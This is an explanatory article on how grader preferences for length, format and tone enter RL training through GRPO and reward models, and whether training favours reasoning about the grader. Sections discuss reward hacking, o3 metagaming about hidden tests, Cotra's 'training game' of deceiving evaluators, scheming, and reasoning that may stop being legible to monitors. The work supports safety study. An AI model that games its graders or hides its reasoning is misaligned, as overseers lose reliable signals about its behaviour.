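# Grader preferences for length, format and tone, and whether they reward reasoning about the grader

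## How a grader's score becomes a training signal

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and write working code. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

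The grader is whatever assigns the score, which may be a person, another neural network or a short program that compares an answer with a key. A grader can judge the substance of an answer correctly, such as whether the solution is right or the code works, and still have quirks, which are stable preferences for features such as length, layout or tone that don't change the substance. A model trained under such a grader will tend to take on the features the grader prefers, and this could happen in two ways. The model could acquire a habit, such as writing longer answers, without representing the grader internally. Or it could work out what the grader is likely to reward and write accordingly. Which of these training favours depends on how a score changes the weights.

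### From score to update

For each prompt, the model samples several answers. They differ because the sampling program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The grader scores every answer, and the training algorithm compares each score with a baseline, roughly the score to expect from this model on this prompt. The difference is the advantage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, builds its account of them on one short formula, which for a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* reads:

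$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

θ stands for the weights, and π(y | x) is the probability that a model with those weights gives to the answer. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more probable. The advantage, *A*, is a number that scales the update, making the answer more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. This policy-gradient update ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training) contains no information about why the answer scored well.

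The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the same *A* multiplies every term. When an answer beats the baseline, training therefore raises the probability of all its tokens, including those that did not affect the score.

Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard choice, trains a second network to predict the reward still to come at each token, so that different tokens can receive different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It drops the second network and measures each answer against the others in its group. For *G* answers with scores r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage of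 answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and the algorithm gives that value to every token of the answer. The formula remains in use; *ReMaRL* (2026), a November paper on a different family of language models, adopts it with only a small constant added below the line to prevent division by zero.

Suppose a model samples four answers to a mathematics problem and one is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.75; dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Advantages calculated this way always sum to zero. If three answers had been correct and one wrong, each correct answer would have got about +0.58 and the wrong one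 about −1.73.

These values follow *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which computes the variance as an average over all *G* answers. Some software divides by *G* − 1 instead, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 for the same scores. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards.

If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if all four are wrong (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). To avoid this, many teams filter their problems before training and keep those that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time, according to Lambert.

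Dividing by the standard deviation is the more contested step. It enlarges the advantages when the scores in a group are close together, so a slight preference can have a substantial effect when answers are otherwise tied. It also gives more weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, one correct answer among sixteen receives an advantage of about +3.87. A variant called Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, which would give that answer +0.94. Lambert reports that this change addresses a bias towards questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, but also notes a drawback. It gives less weight to a rare success on a hard problem, which may be just what the model should learn from.

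Training usually limits how much the advantage can change the model in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to push an answer's probability further once it has moved a set distance within one round of updates. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a frozen reference copy. Both limits can be loose. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of its R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek-AI let probabilities rise elevenfold before clipping applied and gave the drift penalty a weight of 0.001 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). According to Lambert, many later reasoning models dropped the drift penalty altogether.

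### Reward models, checkers and judges

The update needs only a number, and developers have three main ways of producing one without asking a person to score each answer.

For qualities such as clarity or helpfulness there is no answer key, and developers usually train a reward model. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The raters may be people or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes in describing the standard recipe, a carefully prompted language model. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single score r(x, y) at the end of the answer. Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests:

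$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer, and σ is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when the first answer leads by one point, and about 88 percent when it leads by two. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which widens the gap between the preferred answer's score and the other's.

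The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its predictions. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute value. GRPO also removes any such constant when it subtracts the group mean, and *DeepSeekMath* presents this fit with comparative reward models as an advantage of the method.

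The formula also omits the reason an answer won. A rater may choose one answer because the other contains an error, and in another comparison choose the answer with the warmer opening. The fit combines both choices into a single number, and any feature that regularly appears in winning answers can raise the score.

When a program can check the answer, developers often train without a learned grader, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In one of Lambert's examples, the model works out the sum of all primes below 20 and puts its final answer in a box. A simple text search extracts the answer, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77. For code, the checker runs tests. A Fibonacci function, for example, must return 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10. A single failed test usually means a score of zero, though some developers give partial credit. DeepSeek used checkers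 of this kind for mathematics, coding and logic. It didn't use neural reward models for those tasks because it had seen reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the grader. Checkers can also have flaws, since tests cover only the cases somebody wrote down and a correct answer outside the box may count as wrong.

A language-model judge falls between a reward model and a checker. It is an existing model that receives the prompt, one or more answers and instructions for grading. Lambert reproduces an influential judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, in which the judge is told to compare answers impartially and disregard their order, their length and the assistants' names. For training, developers increasingly add a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. One rubric has ten items for grading responses to a request for five obscure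 artefacts to put in a museum exhibition. Some items are close to checkable, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts and whether each comes from a different culture. Others cover engaging language or consistency in "style and format", so presentation is explicitly part of the score, and the judge has to decide what counts as engaging.

A single model may be trained with all of these. In the second reinforcement-learning stage for R1, DeepSeek added together rewards from rule-based checks and reward models. The helpfulness reward model was trained on preferences from a language-model judge, which compared each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. Only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps used the preference-based reward, because *DeepSeek-R1* found that training on it for longer encouraged reward hacking.

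### Why unscored reasoning changes too

Current models usually write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The grader often does not evaluate this reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning sat between the required tags, but did not constrain the reasoning's content. R1's helpfulness model likewise scored only the final summary. However, R1's safety model evaluated the reasoning as well, and process reward models score each step of a solution.

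Reasoning that no grader reads still receives an advantage, because it belongs to the same sampled text as the answer. Write *z* for the reasoning and *a* for the answer. The log-probability of the whole output splits into two parts,

$$\log \pi(z, a \mid x) = \log \pi(z \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, z)$$

and the update multiplies both by the same *A*. Over many samples, the push on a given line of reasoning is therefore proportional to the average advantage of the answers that follow it.

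Suppose half of a model's samples begin by testing a small case and reach the right answer 50 percent of the time, while the rest skip the test and succeed 25 percent of the time. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.375. Samples with the test score 0.125 above that on average and the rest score 0.125 below it, so training makes testing more common even though the grader never saw a test. Training has no net effect on a stock phrase that appears equally often before right and wrong answers. In a single batch the credit is much cruder, and faulty reasoning that happens to produce the correct number is also reinforced.

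Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe this kind of training as a search for chains of thought that make a high-reward answer more likely. They expect the useful ones to be mostly readable, since the models first learned from human text. For example, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The model also came to check its reasoning and explore alternatives more, and at one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" often in its reflections, although nobody had rewarded these changes directly.

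### Reasoning about the grader

The same process can reinforce grader reasoning, which is computation, written out or not, about what the grader will check or like. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the earliest date in a list, and the model writes in its chain of thought, "The hidden tests probably include an empty list, so return None there. The grader may also like a comment at the top." The remark about tests concerns substance, since handling an empty list is part of making the code work, while the remark about the comment concerns a quirk of the grader.

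The finished code doesn't show why a model returned None or added the comment. The model could have returned None because an empty list has no earliest date, which is reasoning about the task, and it could have added the comment out of habit.

Real chains of thought contain similar passages. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) quotes a version of OpenAI's o3 model working on an impossible coding task, where it considers "hidden tests not visible" that might run after it submits. In another scenario, the model speculates that a language model will score how believable its response is. The paper defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's narrative, which only partly overlaps with reasoning about a grader. Metagaming includes reasoning about a monitor that assigns no score and so isn't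 a grader. It excludes cases where the scenario itself supplies all the information about feedback, so a model that works through a rubric printed in its prompt is reasoning about a grader but not metagaming. The paper also counts incorrect reasoning, as when a model guesses wrongly what the environment rewards and acts on the guess.

A model can also reason about its grader without putting the reasoning into words. To produce each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in many layers, and these can encode a guess about the grader that never appears in the text. The policy-gradient update changes the weights that produced the tokens, so it can strengthen unwritten reasoning as readily as written reasoning, if the reasoning helped raise the score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that metagaming might not require verbalization and may not stay legible as training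 continues. If a chain of thought never mentions a grader, the model may have acted from habit, or it may have reasoned about the grader without writing that down.

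## Graders that are right on substance and consistent in their quirks

A grader hands the training algorithm one number, but it helps to think of that number as a sum:

$$R(x,y) = S(x,y) + q(x,y)$$

*S* is the score for substance, and *q* is what the grader adds or subtracts for features that don't change the substance. In the simplest case, *S* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only differences between answers' scores affect the update, so you can find a quirk by comparing the scores of two answers with the same substance, one with a given feature and one without.

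A grader is right on substance if no quirk can lift a wrong answer above a correct one. The closer together the substance scores are, the smaller the quirks must be. If code that passes nine tests out of ten scores 0.9, a bonus of 0.2 for tidy comments puts it ahead of uncommented code that passes all ten. Under all-or-nothing scoring, where code scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, the same bonus could not put failing code ahead.

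### Bonus, tie-breaker and gate

Let *f* be 1 if an answer has the feature the grader favors and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the size of the preference. A bonus adds *b* to the score of any answer with the feature, right or wrong. A tie-breaker adds *b* only if the answer is also correct. A gate sets the score to zero if the feature is missing, however good the answer is.

| Form | Score | Correct, with feature | Correct, without | Wrong, with feature | Wrong, without |
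|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | S + b·f | 1 + b | 1 | b | 0 |
| Tie-breaker | S + b·S·f | 1 + b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | S·f | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A grader with a bonus is right on substance as long as *b* is below 1, and a grader with a tie-breaker always is. A gate qualifies only narrowly, because it never scores a wrong answer above a correct one but gives both zero when the correct answer is in the wrong form. A stricter definition, requiring every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one, would exclude gates.

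There are also intermediate forms. A multiplier that can only be 0 or 1 is a gate, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply a quality score by a diversity score between 0 and 1, partly because adding two scores on different scales can lead a model to favour one of them.

A grader that is right on substance scores every correct answer above every wrong one, but training against it can still reduce accuracy because training responds to average scores. Suppose a model's short answers are right 40 percent of the time and its long ones 55 percent, and the grader prefers short answers by 0.25. If the grader adds this as a bonus to every short answer, short answers average 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 and long ones 0.55, so training favours the less accurate style, even though no wrong answer outscores a correct one. If the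 preference is only a tie-breaker between correct answers, short answers average 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.50, so training favours the long ones.

An experiment at NVIDIA roughly matched this arithmetic. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of answers to AIME problems that ran over the limit fell from 85.6 to 2.1 percent, and accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 percent. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5, which puts every correct answer strictly above every wrong one, changed the over-limit share by less than half a percentage point. Giving the length point only to correct answers had a larger effect than halving its weight. Accuracy recovered to 53.3 percent, and 29.2 percent of answers ran over the limit.

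### Two senses of "consistent"

A grader's quirks can be called consistent in two senses. A uniform quirk is the same preference for every grader and every task, so a heading earns an extra 0.05 on a proof, a recipe or a bug report. A grader-specific quirk is stable within each grader but differs between graders. For example, one grader may always add 0.05 for a heading while another always subtracts 0.05. If each grades half of the training prompts, always writing headings earns no extra reward on average.

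The evidence on language-model judges points mostly to quirks specific to each grader. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers then fitted the attribute weights that best predicted each judge's overall choices. Weights fitted on separate halves of the data matched closely for each judge, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness, while the newer Gemma-4-31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness. The weights describe the judges' choices rather than their internal workings, but a model trained with one of these judges would be rewarded according to those choices.

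*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, also compares variation within and between judges. Scores for the same output varied two to four times as much across three judges as across repeated runs of one judge. Part of that gap doesn't matter for training. One judge's average faithfulness score was 0.075 higher than another's, but if a single judge scores the whole group of answers, subtracting the group mean removes such an offset. A quirk then affects training only if it changes the score differences between answers.

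Graders are also only partly consistent with themselves. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with themselves across repeated trials 86 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, where the model draws each token from its unaltered probabilities. This noise differs from both uniform and grader-specific quirks because random errors tend to cancel over many groups, while a stable preference pushes the same way each time.

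Such judges may not be right on substance. When two of Cao and colleagues' judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66.0 percent of the time. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of judges in alignment benchmarks, found that the judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. The assumption that a grader never misjudges substance is therefore an idealisation for judges, though it is more accurate for programs that check an answer against a key.

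### Stated and unstated preferences

A preference is stated if it appears in the model's prompt, as in "answer in under 100 words", and unstated if the model can learn of it only from scores or by guessing. Developers often write criteria down for the grader alone, and these count as unstated because the model can't read them.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, use both kinds in a single reward. Small programs check hard constraints that come from the prompt itself, such as word limits and required phrases, so the model has seen them. A language-model judge then works through a rubric written in advance for that prompt, marking each item yes, part or no; the model sees the prompt but not the rubric. The judge also gives an overall mark out of ten without any list of criteria for that prompt. The total is

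$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where *s_r*, *s_c* and *s_g* are the rubric, program and overall scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets how much the overall mark counts. With α at 1, raising that mark from 6 to 9 adds 0.1 to the reward. A judge's unstated taste could easily account for some of that.

A rubric names criteria but leaves the judge to weigh them against one another, as Cao and colleagues point out. People have the same difficulty. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Nutanong, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination, using the official grading rules and a model answer to each question. The examiners split two to one between different readings of the rules. Of 26 language models given the same material, 22 scored in or near the range of the two examiners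 who agreed, and only one came near the third. Language-model judges can thus share a preference on a point the written rules leave open. This brings them somewhat closer to a uniform quirk than the attribute weights alone would suggest.

### Why five hundredths of a point can matter

Under GRPO, a grader preference worth 0.05 can carry the same weight as a full point for being correct, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

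Four sampled answers are all correct, and the grader gives one of them 0.05 extra for a heading. The scores are 1.05, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.0125 and a standard deviation, calculated as before, of about 0.0217. The answer with the heading is 0.0375 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.0375 / 0.0217, or about +1.73, the same as for the only correct answer among four in the earlier example. The other three are 0.0125 below the mean and get −0.58, as the wrong answers did.

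The size of the preference has cancelled. *SAPD* (2026) gives the general form. If the scores are a common base plus α times a fixed pattern *v*, the advantages are

$$A = \frac{\alpha\,(v - \bar v)}{\alpha\, s(v) + \eta}$$

where *s(v)* is the standard deviation of the pattern and η is the small constant that prevents division by zero. Without η, α disappears from the formula. With η at 0.0001, the heading still earns about +1.72, and a preference worth only 0.0001 earns about +0.52. Software that divides by *G* − 1 in the standard deviation gives +1.5 in both groups instead of +1.73; as *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows, normalisation removes the absolute scale under either convention. In a group of two answers, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), only the sign of the difference survives.

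A result about right-or-wrong scores makes the equivalence more precise. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if *k* of *G* answers are correct, the GRPO update from that prompt is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the correct answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. Because scale cancels, the formula also describes a group in which every answer is correct and *k* of them have a heading, with $\bar s_+$ now averaged over the answers with a heading and $\bar s_-$ over those without. Training on that group teaches the model to write headings just as it would otherwise teach it to answer correctly.

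The effect depends on the answers being otherwise tied. If two of the four answers are wrong and one of the two correct ones has the heading, the scores are 1.05, 1, 0 and 0, and the correct answers get advantages of about +1.05 and +0.95. The heading then makes a difference of about 0.10, compared with 2.31 in the all-correct group.

Ties are common. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. A pure 0/1 checker provides no training signal in those groups, so any signal there comes from the grader's quirks. A bonus affects both kinds of group, while a tie-breaker affects only the all-correct ones. The all-correct share also grows as a model improves. With eight independent samples, the chance of an all-correct group is 0.4 percent for a problem the model solves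 half the time and 66 percent for one it solves 95 percent of the time. Many teams start training with only problems whose solve rates are below 80 percent, which keeps that chance below 17 percent for each problem until the model gets better at them.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar amplification in a recommendation system that scored items by the share of people who had named them. In a group with a single hit, an item could get the same advantage whether one person in 40 or all 40 had named it. The paper treats this as a worst case, not typical behaviour.

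Some training methods leave the division out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced the best known of them, Dr. GRPO, whose advantage is simply

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Dr. GRPO was designed to correct the tilt towards very easy and very hard questions, not grader quirks. It also stops dividing each answer's contribution by its length. An older method, RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out"), compares each answer's score with the mean score of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that this equals the Dr. GRPO advantage multiplied by *G*/(*G* − 1), where *G* is the number of answers sampled per question.

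| Method | Advantage | One of four correct answers earns 0.05 extra | Only one of four answers is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | (score − mean) / standard deviation | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Dr. GRPO | score − mean | +0.0375 | +0.75 |
| RLOO | score − mean of the others | +0.05 | +1 |

Without the division, the heading counts for a twentieth as much as correctness, as it does in the grader's scores. Large models have been trained this way too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports subtracting only the mean to compute the advantage, with a reward that combined correctness, a length penalty and a check on language consistency. DAPO, another popular variant, keeps the division but discards groups whose scores are all equal. A quirk worth 0.05 is enough to keep an all-correct group in training if the filter uses the total score, but not if it uses correctness alone.

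Dropping the division helped in one experiment and hurt in another. Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. They attribute the gain to reduced noise, since the division magnifies tiny differences between answers of nearly equal quality. They found little effect on mathematics with 0/1 scores. The NVIDIA group trained a model to call software tools, with up to three points for a correct call and one for the required format. With the division, 76.3 percent of its outputs had the right format, and without it none did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The arithmetic suggests another reason, which they did not test. The division gives extra weight to groups whose answers differ only in format, so without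 it the format reward may have been too weak to learn from.

Their own method normalises each reward separately before adding them up. A small extra reward then gets the same weight as correctness, even in mixed groups, unless developers lower its weight. This works only for rewards computed separately, because a preference within a reward model's single score can't be isolated and reweighted.

### Cases on the boundary

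All of this assumes that someone can tell substance from style. The distinction often depends on what the task was, and the prompt may not make that clear.

A rater's preference for brevity is part of the task when it reflects what users want. Six paragraphs are a worse answer to someone who asks which time zone Lima is in. The preference becomes a quirk if the rater also marks down a full derivation that a student asked for. A useful test is whether the preference would change if the user's needs did. Applying this test to real votes is hard. When the organisation LMSYS statistically removed the influence of length and formatting from human votes on chatbots, the ranking of models changed, but LMSYS also acknowledges in *Does style matter?* (2024) that people care about how an answer is expressed as well as what it contains. Arena, which ran a similar analysis for positive tone, warns that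 tone may be correlated with answer quality, in which case correcting for tone would also remove some substance. Length preferences also vary between datasets, as Cao and colleagues found that wordier responses tended to win in one reference dataset and lose in another.

The same problem is sharper with a judge who prefers readable code. Readability is a quirk when a program will run only once, since passing the tests is the whole task, but clear names and a sensible structure are part of making code work when a team will maintain it for years. Even then, a judge's idea of "readable" can include a comment at the top of every file, which helps nobody. People will disagree about which preferences are quirks, depending on whether they think the task ends when the tests pass or when a colleague has to change the code.

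A checker may reject 0.5 when the answer key says 1/2. If the prompt asked for a fraction, the checker is enforcing the task. If it didn't, the checker is making an error on substance, because the two numbers are equal. A program that compared the values symbolically would accept both. The faulty checker still passes the ranking test because, like a gate, it gives zero to both 0.5 and the wrong answer 1/3, so neither outranks the other. It also gives the model in training the same incentive to write fractions as a deliberate format rule would. Whether to call this a quirk or a bug depends on whether one is studying the incentive or auditing the checker.

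A rater who rewards agreement with a false belief is usually making an error on substance. If a user insists that antibiotics cure colds and the rater prefers the answer that agrees, the rater has ranked a wrong answer above a correct one. It would be only a quirk if both answers corrected the user and the rater chose the gentler one, and it would be part of the task if the user had asked for a speech in the voice of someone who holds the belief. Cao and colleagues distinguish factual claims, which outside evidence can settle, from judgments about whether an answer is detailed enough, which it can't. A rater who shares the false belief may still dispute the error, because they are trying to reward the truth. Developers who define success as the rater's approval have no separate measure of substance to check that choice against, and a reward model trained on it will score the agreement as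 quality.

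## When reasoning about the grader earns more than a habit does

A heading earns the same bonus whether the model wrote it from habit or because it had worked out that the grader likes headings. There is nevertheless an argument that training will favour the working-out. It has four premises:

1. The grader has a quirk.
2. Answers that satisfy the quirk score higher.
3. A model satisfies the quirk more often when it reasons about the grader than when it doesn't.
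4. Training makes more common whatever goes with higher scores.

If all four are true, training makes grader reasoning more common. *Demand characteristics* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes nearly the same argument. The title is a term from psychology for cues that let people in an experiment guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly. The post's example, which is partly fictional, is a guard in the 1971 Stanford prison experiment who has read the lead researcher's earlier work. He hears the researchers behind the wall react whenever he is cruel to a prisoner, so he becomes crueller. According to the post, a language model is in a similar position because the text it learned from describes reward models, rubrics and safety tests. If guessing what the grader rewards happens to raise the model's score, training will strengthen the guessing, even if the model doesn't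 want a high score.

### Testing the premises

Cao and colleagues' attribute weights for 21 language-model judges show that such judges have quirks. A grader that rewarded exactly what its developers intended would leave nothing to exploit. As *Demand characteristics* concedes, a model that studied such a grader would write the same answers as a model that simply did the task. The two models' scores differ when a grader rewards a proxy, such as a confident tone in place of a correct answer, or can't tell skill from the appearance of skill.

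Satisfying a grader's quirk raises the score by definition, though not always by the full amount. If a tie-breaker adds 0.1 to correct answers only, a model that is right half the time gains 0.05 on average. Side effects can cancel this gain. If a grader rewards long answers, for example, the extra paragraphs may introduce mistakes that lose the model as many points as the length adds.

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, starts from graders with worse faults. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model, named Alex, on human feedback across many kinds of task. Alex understands how its training works, so Cotra argues that it would learn to "play the training game". It would make its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators and knowingly go against their intentions whenever that earned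 more reward. In one example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex scores higher by keeping quiet about heliocentrism. That evaluator is wrong on substance, but other examples are closer to quirks, such as acting more charming, as a barista does for tips.

Cotra compares playing the game with being straightforwardly honest. Honesty can at best tie, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realise that deceiving its evaluators would earn more reward. The argument against honesty is persuasive, but a model with a plain habit of flattery would also outscore the honest one, and it could do so without representing its evaluators at all. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reasoning about the grader earns more than such a habit.

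*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models will fake good behaviour to gain power later, leaves more room for this possibility. It compares models to engineers in a widget factory. One engineer works for good performance reviews, another tries to make the widgets the company wants, and a third wants to make a slightly different widget that the reviewers also happen to like. All three get good reviews, but only the one who works for the reviews is playing the training game. Carlsmith points out that reinforcement learning alone doesn't settle which engineer a model will resemble.

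In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) raises an objection to the premise that reasoning helps a model satisfy the quirk. Reasoning about reward can help only if the model already does some of it, and Turner argues that reward doesn't create such thoughts by itself. Suppose developers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations active at the time, which concern rubbish and bins. Turner compares the thought "putting this away will lead to reward" to the thought "putting this away will lead to the wall being blue" in a blue room. Both thoughts are true, but nothing so far gives the robot a reason to have either.

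This is a good objection for a robot that begins training knowing nothing, but a weaker one for a language model, which has read about reward, graders and hidden tests before reinforcement learning begins. Turner writes that the essay's analysis doesn't yet cover pretrained language models. Pretraining explains why a model would think about its grader, but those thoughts must also be right often enough to earn more reward than the habit does. For example, a model that thinks its grader likes headings, when the grader dislikes them, would do better not to think about the grader.

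The remaining claim is that training makes whatever correlates with higher scores more common. Training applies a single advantage to the whole sampled answer, so an update that rewards a heading also strengthens any remark in the chain of thought that the grader may like headings, even if the model would have written the heading anyway.

Over many samples, the effect of training on a remark about the grader depends on comparing answers that were identical up to the point where the remark could appear. Each token is sampled at random, so some of these answers include the remark and others don't, much as in a randomised trial. If both kinds satisfy the quirk equally often and otherwise score the same, the updates for and against the remark cancel on average. Training therefore reinforces reasoning about the grader for causing headings, but not for merely appearing alongside them.

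A useless remark can still become more common during training if it tends to occur in a useful kind of reasoning. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought are long, with an average score of 0.7, and half are short, with an average of 0.5. A fifth of the long ones mention the grader, with no effect on the answer. Answers with a mention then average 0.7 and the rest about 0.59, so the mention appears to raise the score. Training favours long chains of thought, and if their share rises from 50 to 90 percent, the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 10 to 18 percent. A rise in such mentions during training is therefore weak evidence that they improve the score.

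### What the reasoning has to earn

One inequality covers what the premises require. Let *b* be the value of the quirk. The model satisfies it with probability *m* when it reasons about the grader and with probability *h* when it doesn't. Let *c* be the amount by which the reasoning lowers the score for other reasons. If answers average *S* on substance, the average scores are *S* + *bm* − *c* with the reasoning and *S* + *bh* without it. The difference is

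$$(S + bm - c) - (S + bh) = b(m-h) - c$$

so grader reasoning gains when *b*(*m* − *h*) exceeds *c*. With *b* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.01, the reasoning must raise the chance of satisfying the quirk by more than ten percentage points. The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate three situations.

| Situation | h | m | b(m − h) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early training, one constant quirk | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
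| Late training, the same quirk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Two equally common graders with opposite tastes | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.04 | +0.03 |

Early in training, the model writes headings only 40 percent of the time unless it reasons about the grader, so the reasoning increases its reward. By late training, it almost always writes headings even without that reasoning, which then adds nothing but still uses tokens.

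Two graders may have opposite tastes, with one adding 0.1 for a heading and the other adding 0.1 for leaving it out. If each marks half of the answers, a habit that ignores which grader is marking satisfies the grader half the time, whether the model writes headings always, never or at random. No such habit can raise *h* above 0.5, so the gain from reasoning about the grader stays at 0.03. But if one grader marks 80 percent of the answers, a habit that suits that grader reaches an *h* of 0.8, and the gain from reasoning falls to zero.

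Even the early gain of 0.04 may come to little, because the habit is growing at the same time. Meinke (2026), in *Physics of RL*, offers a toy model of such a race. It sorts sampled answers into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and gives each kind its own average score. The "skill gap" between the two averages corresponds to *b*(*m* − *h*) − *c* here. The average score across all answers, with *p* for the share that involve the reasoning, is

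$$J = p\,(S + bm - c) + (1-p)(S + bh)$$

Meinke represents each probability by a number that an S-shaped function turns into a value between 0 and 1, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Applied to the heading example, an update that follows the slope of *J* pushes the two numbers at these rates:

$$\text{reasoning: } p(1-p)\,[\,b(m-h)-c\,] \qquad\quad \text{habit: } (1-p)\,b\,h(1-h)$$

Suppose 1 percent of samples include grader reasoning at the start. With the early-training numbers, the push on reasoning is about 0.0004 and the push on the habit is about 0.024, sixty times as strong. If both learn at the same speed and *m* stays at 0.9, grader reasoning rises only from 1 to about 1.01 percent of samples before *h* reaches 0.8 and the gain ends. If it starts at 30 percent, it reaches about 41 percent. On these assumptions, a constant quirk barely increases grader reasoning that starts out rare.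 With two opposed graders, the habit never becomes good enough to end the gain, so even rare reasoning has enough time to grow.

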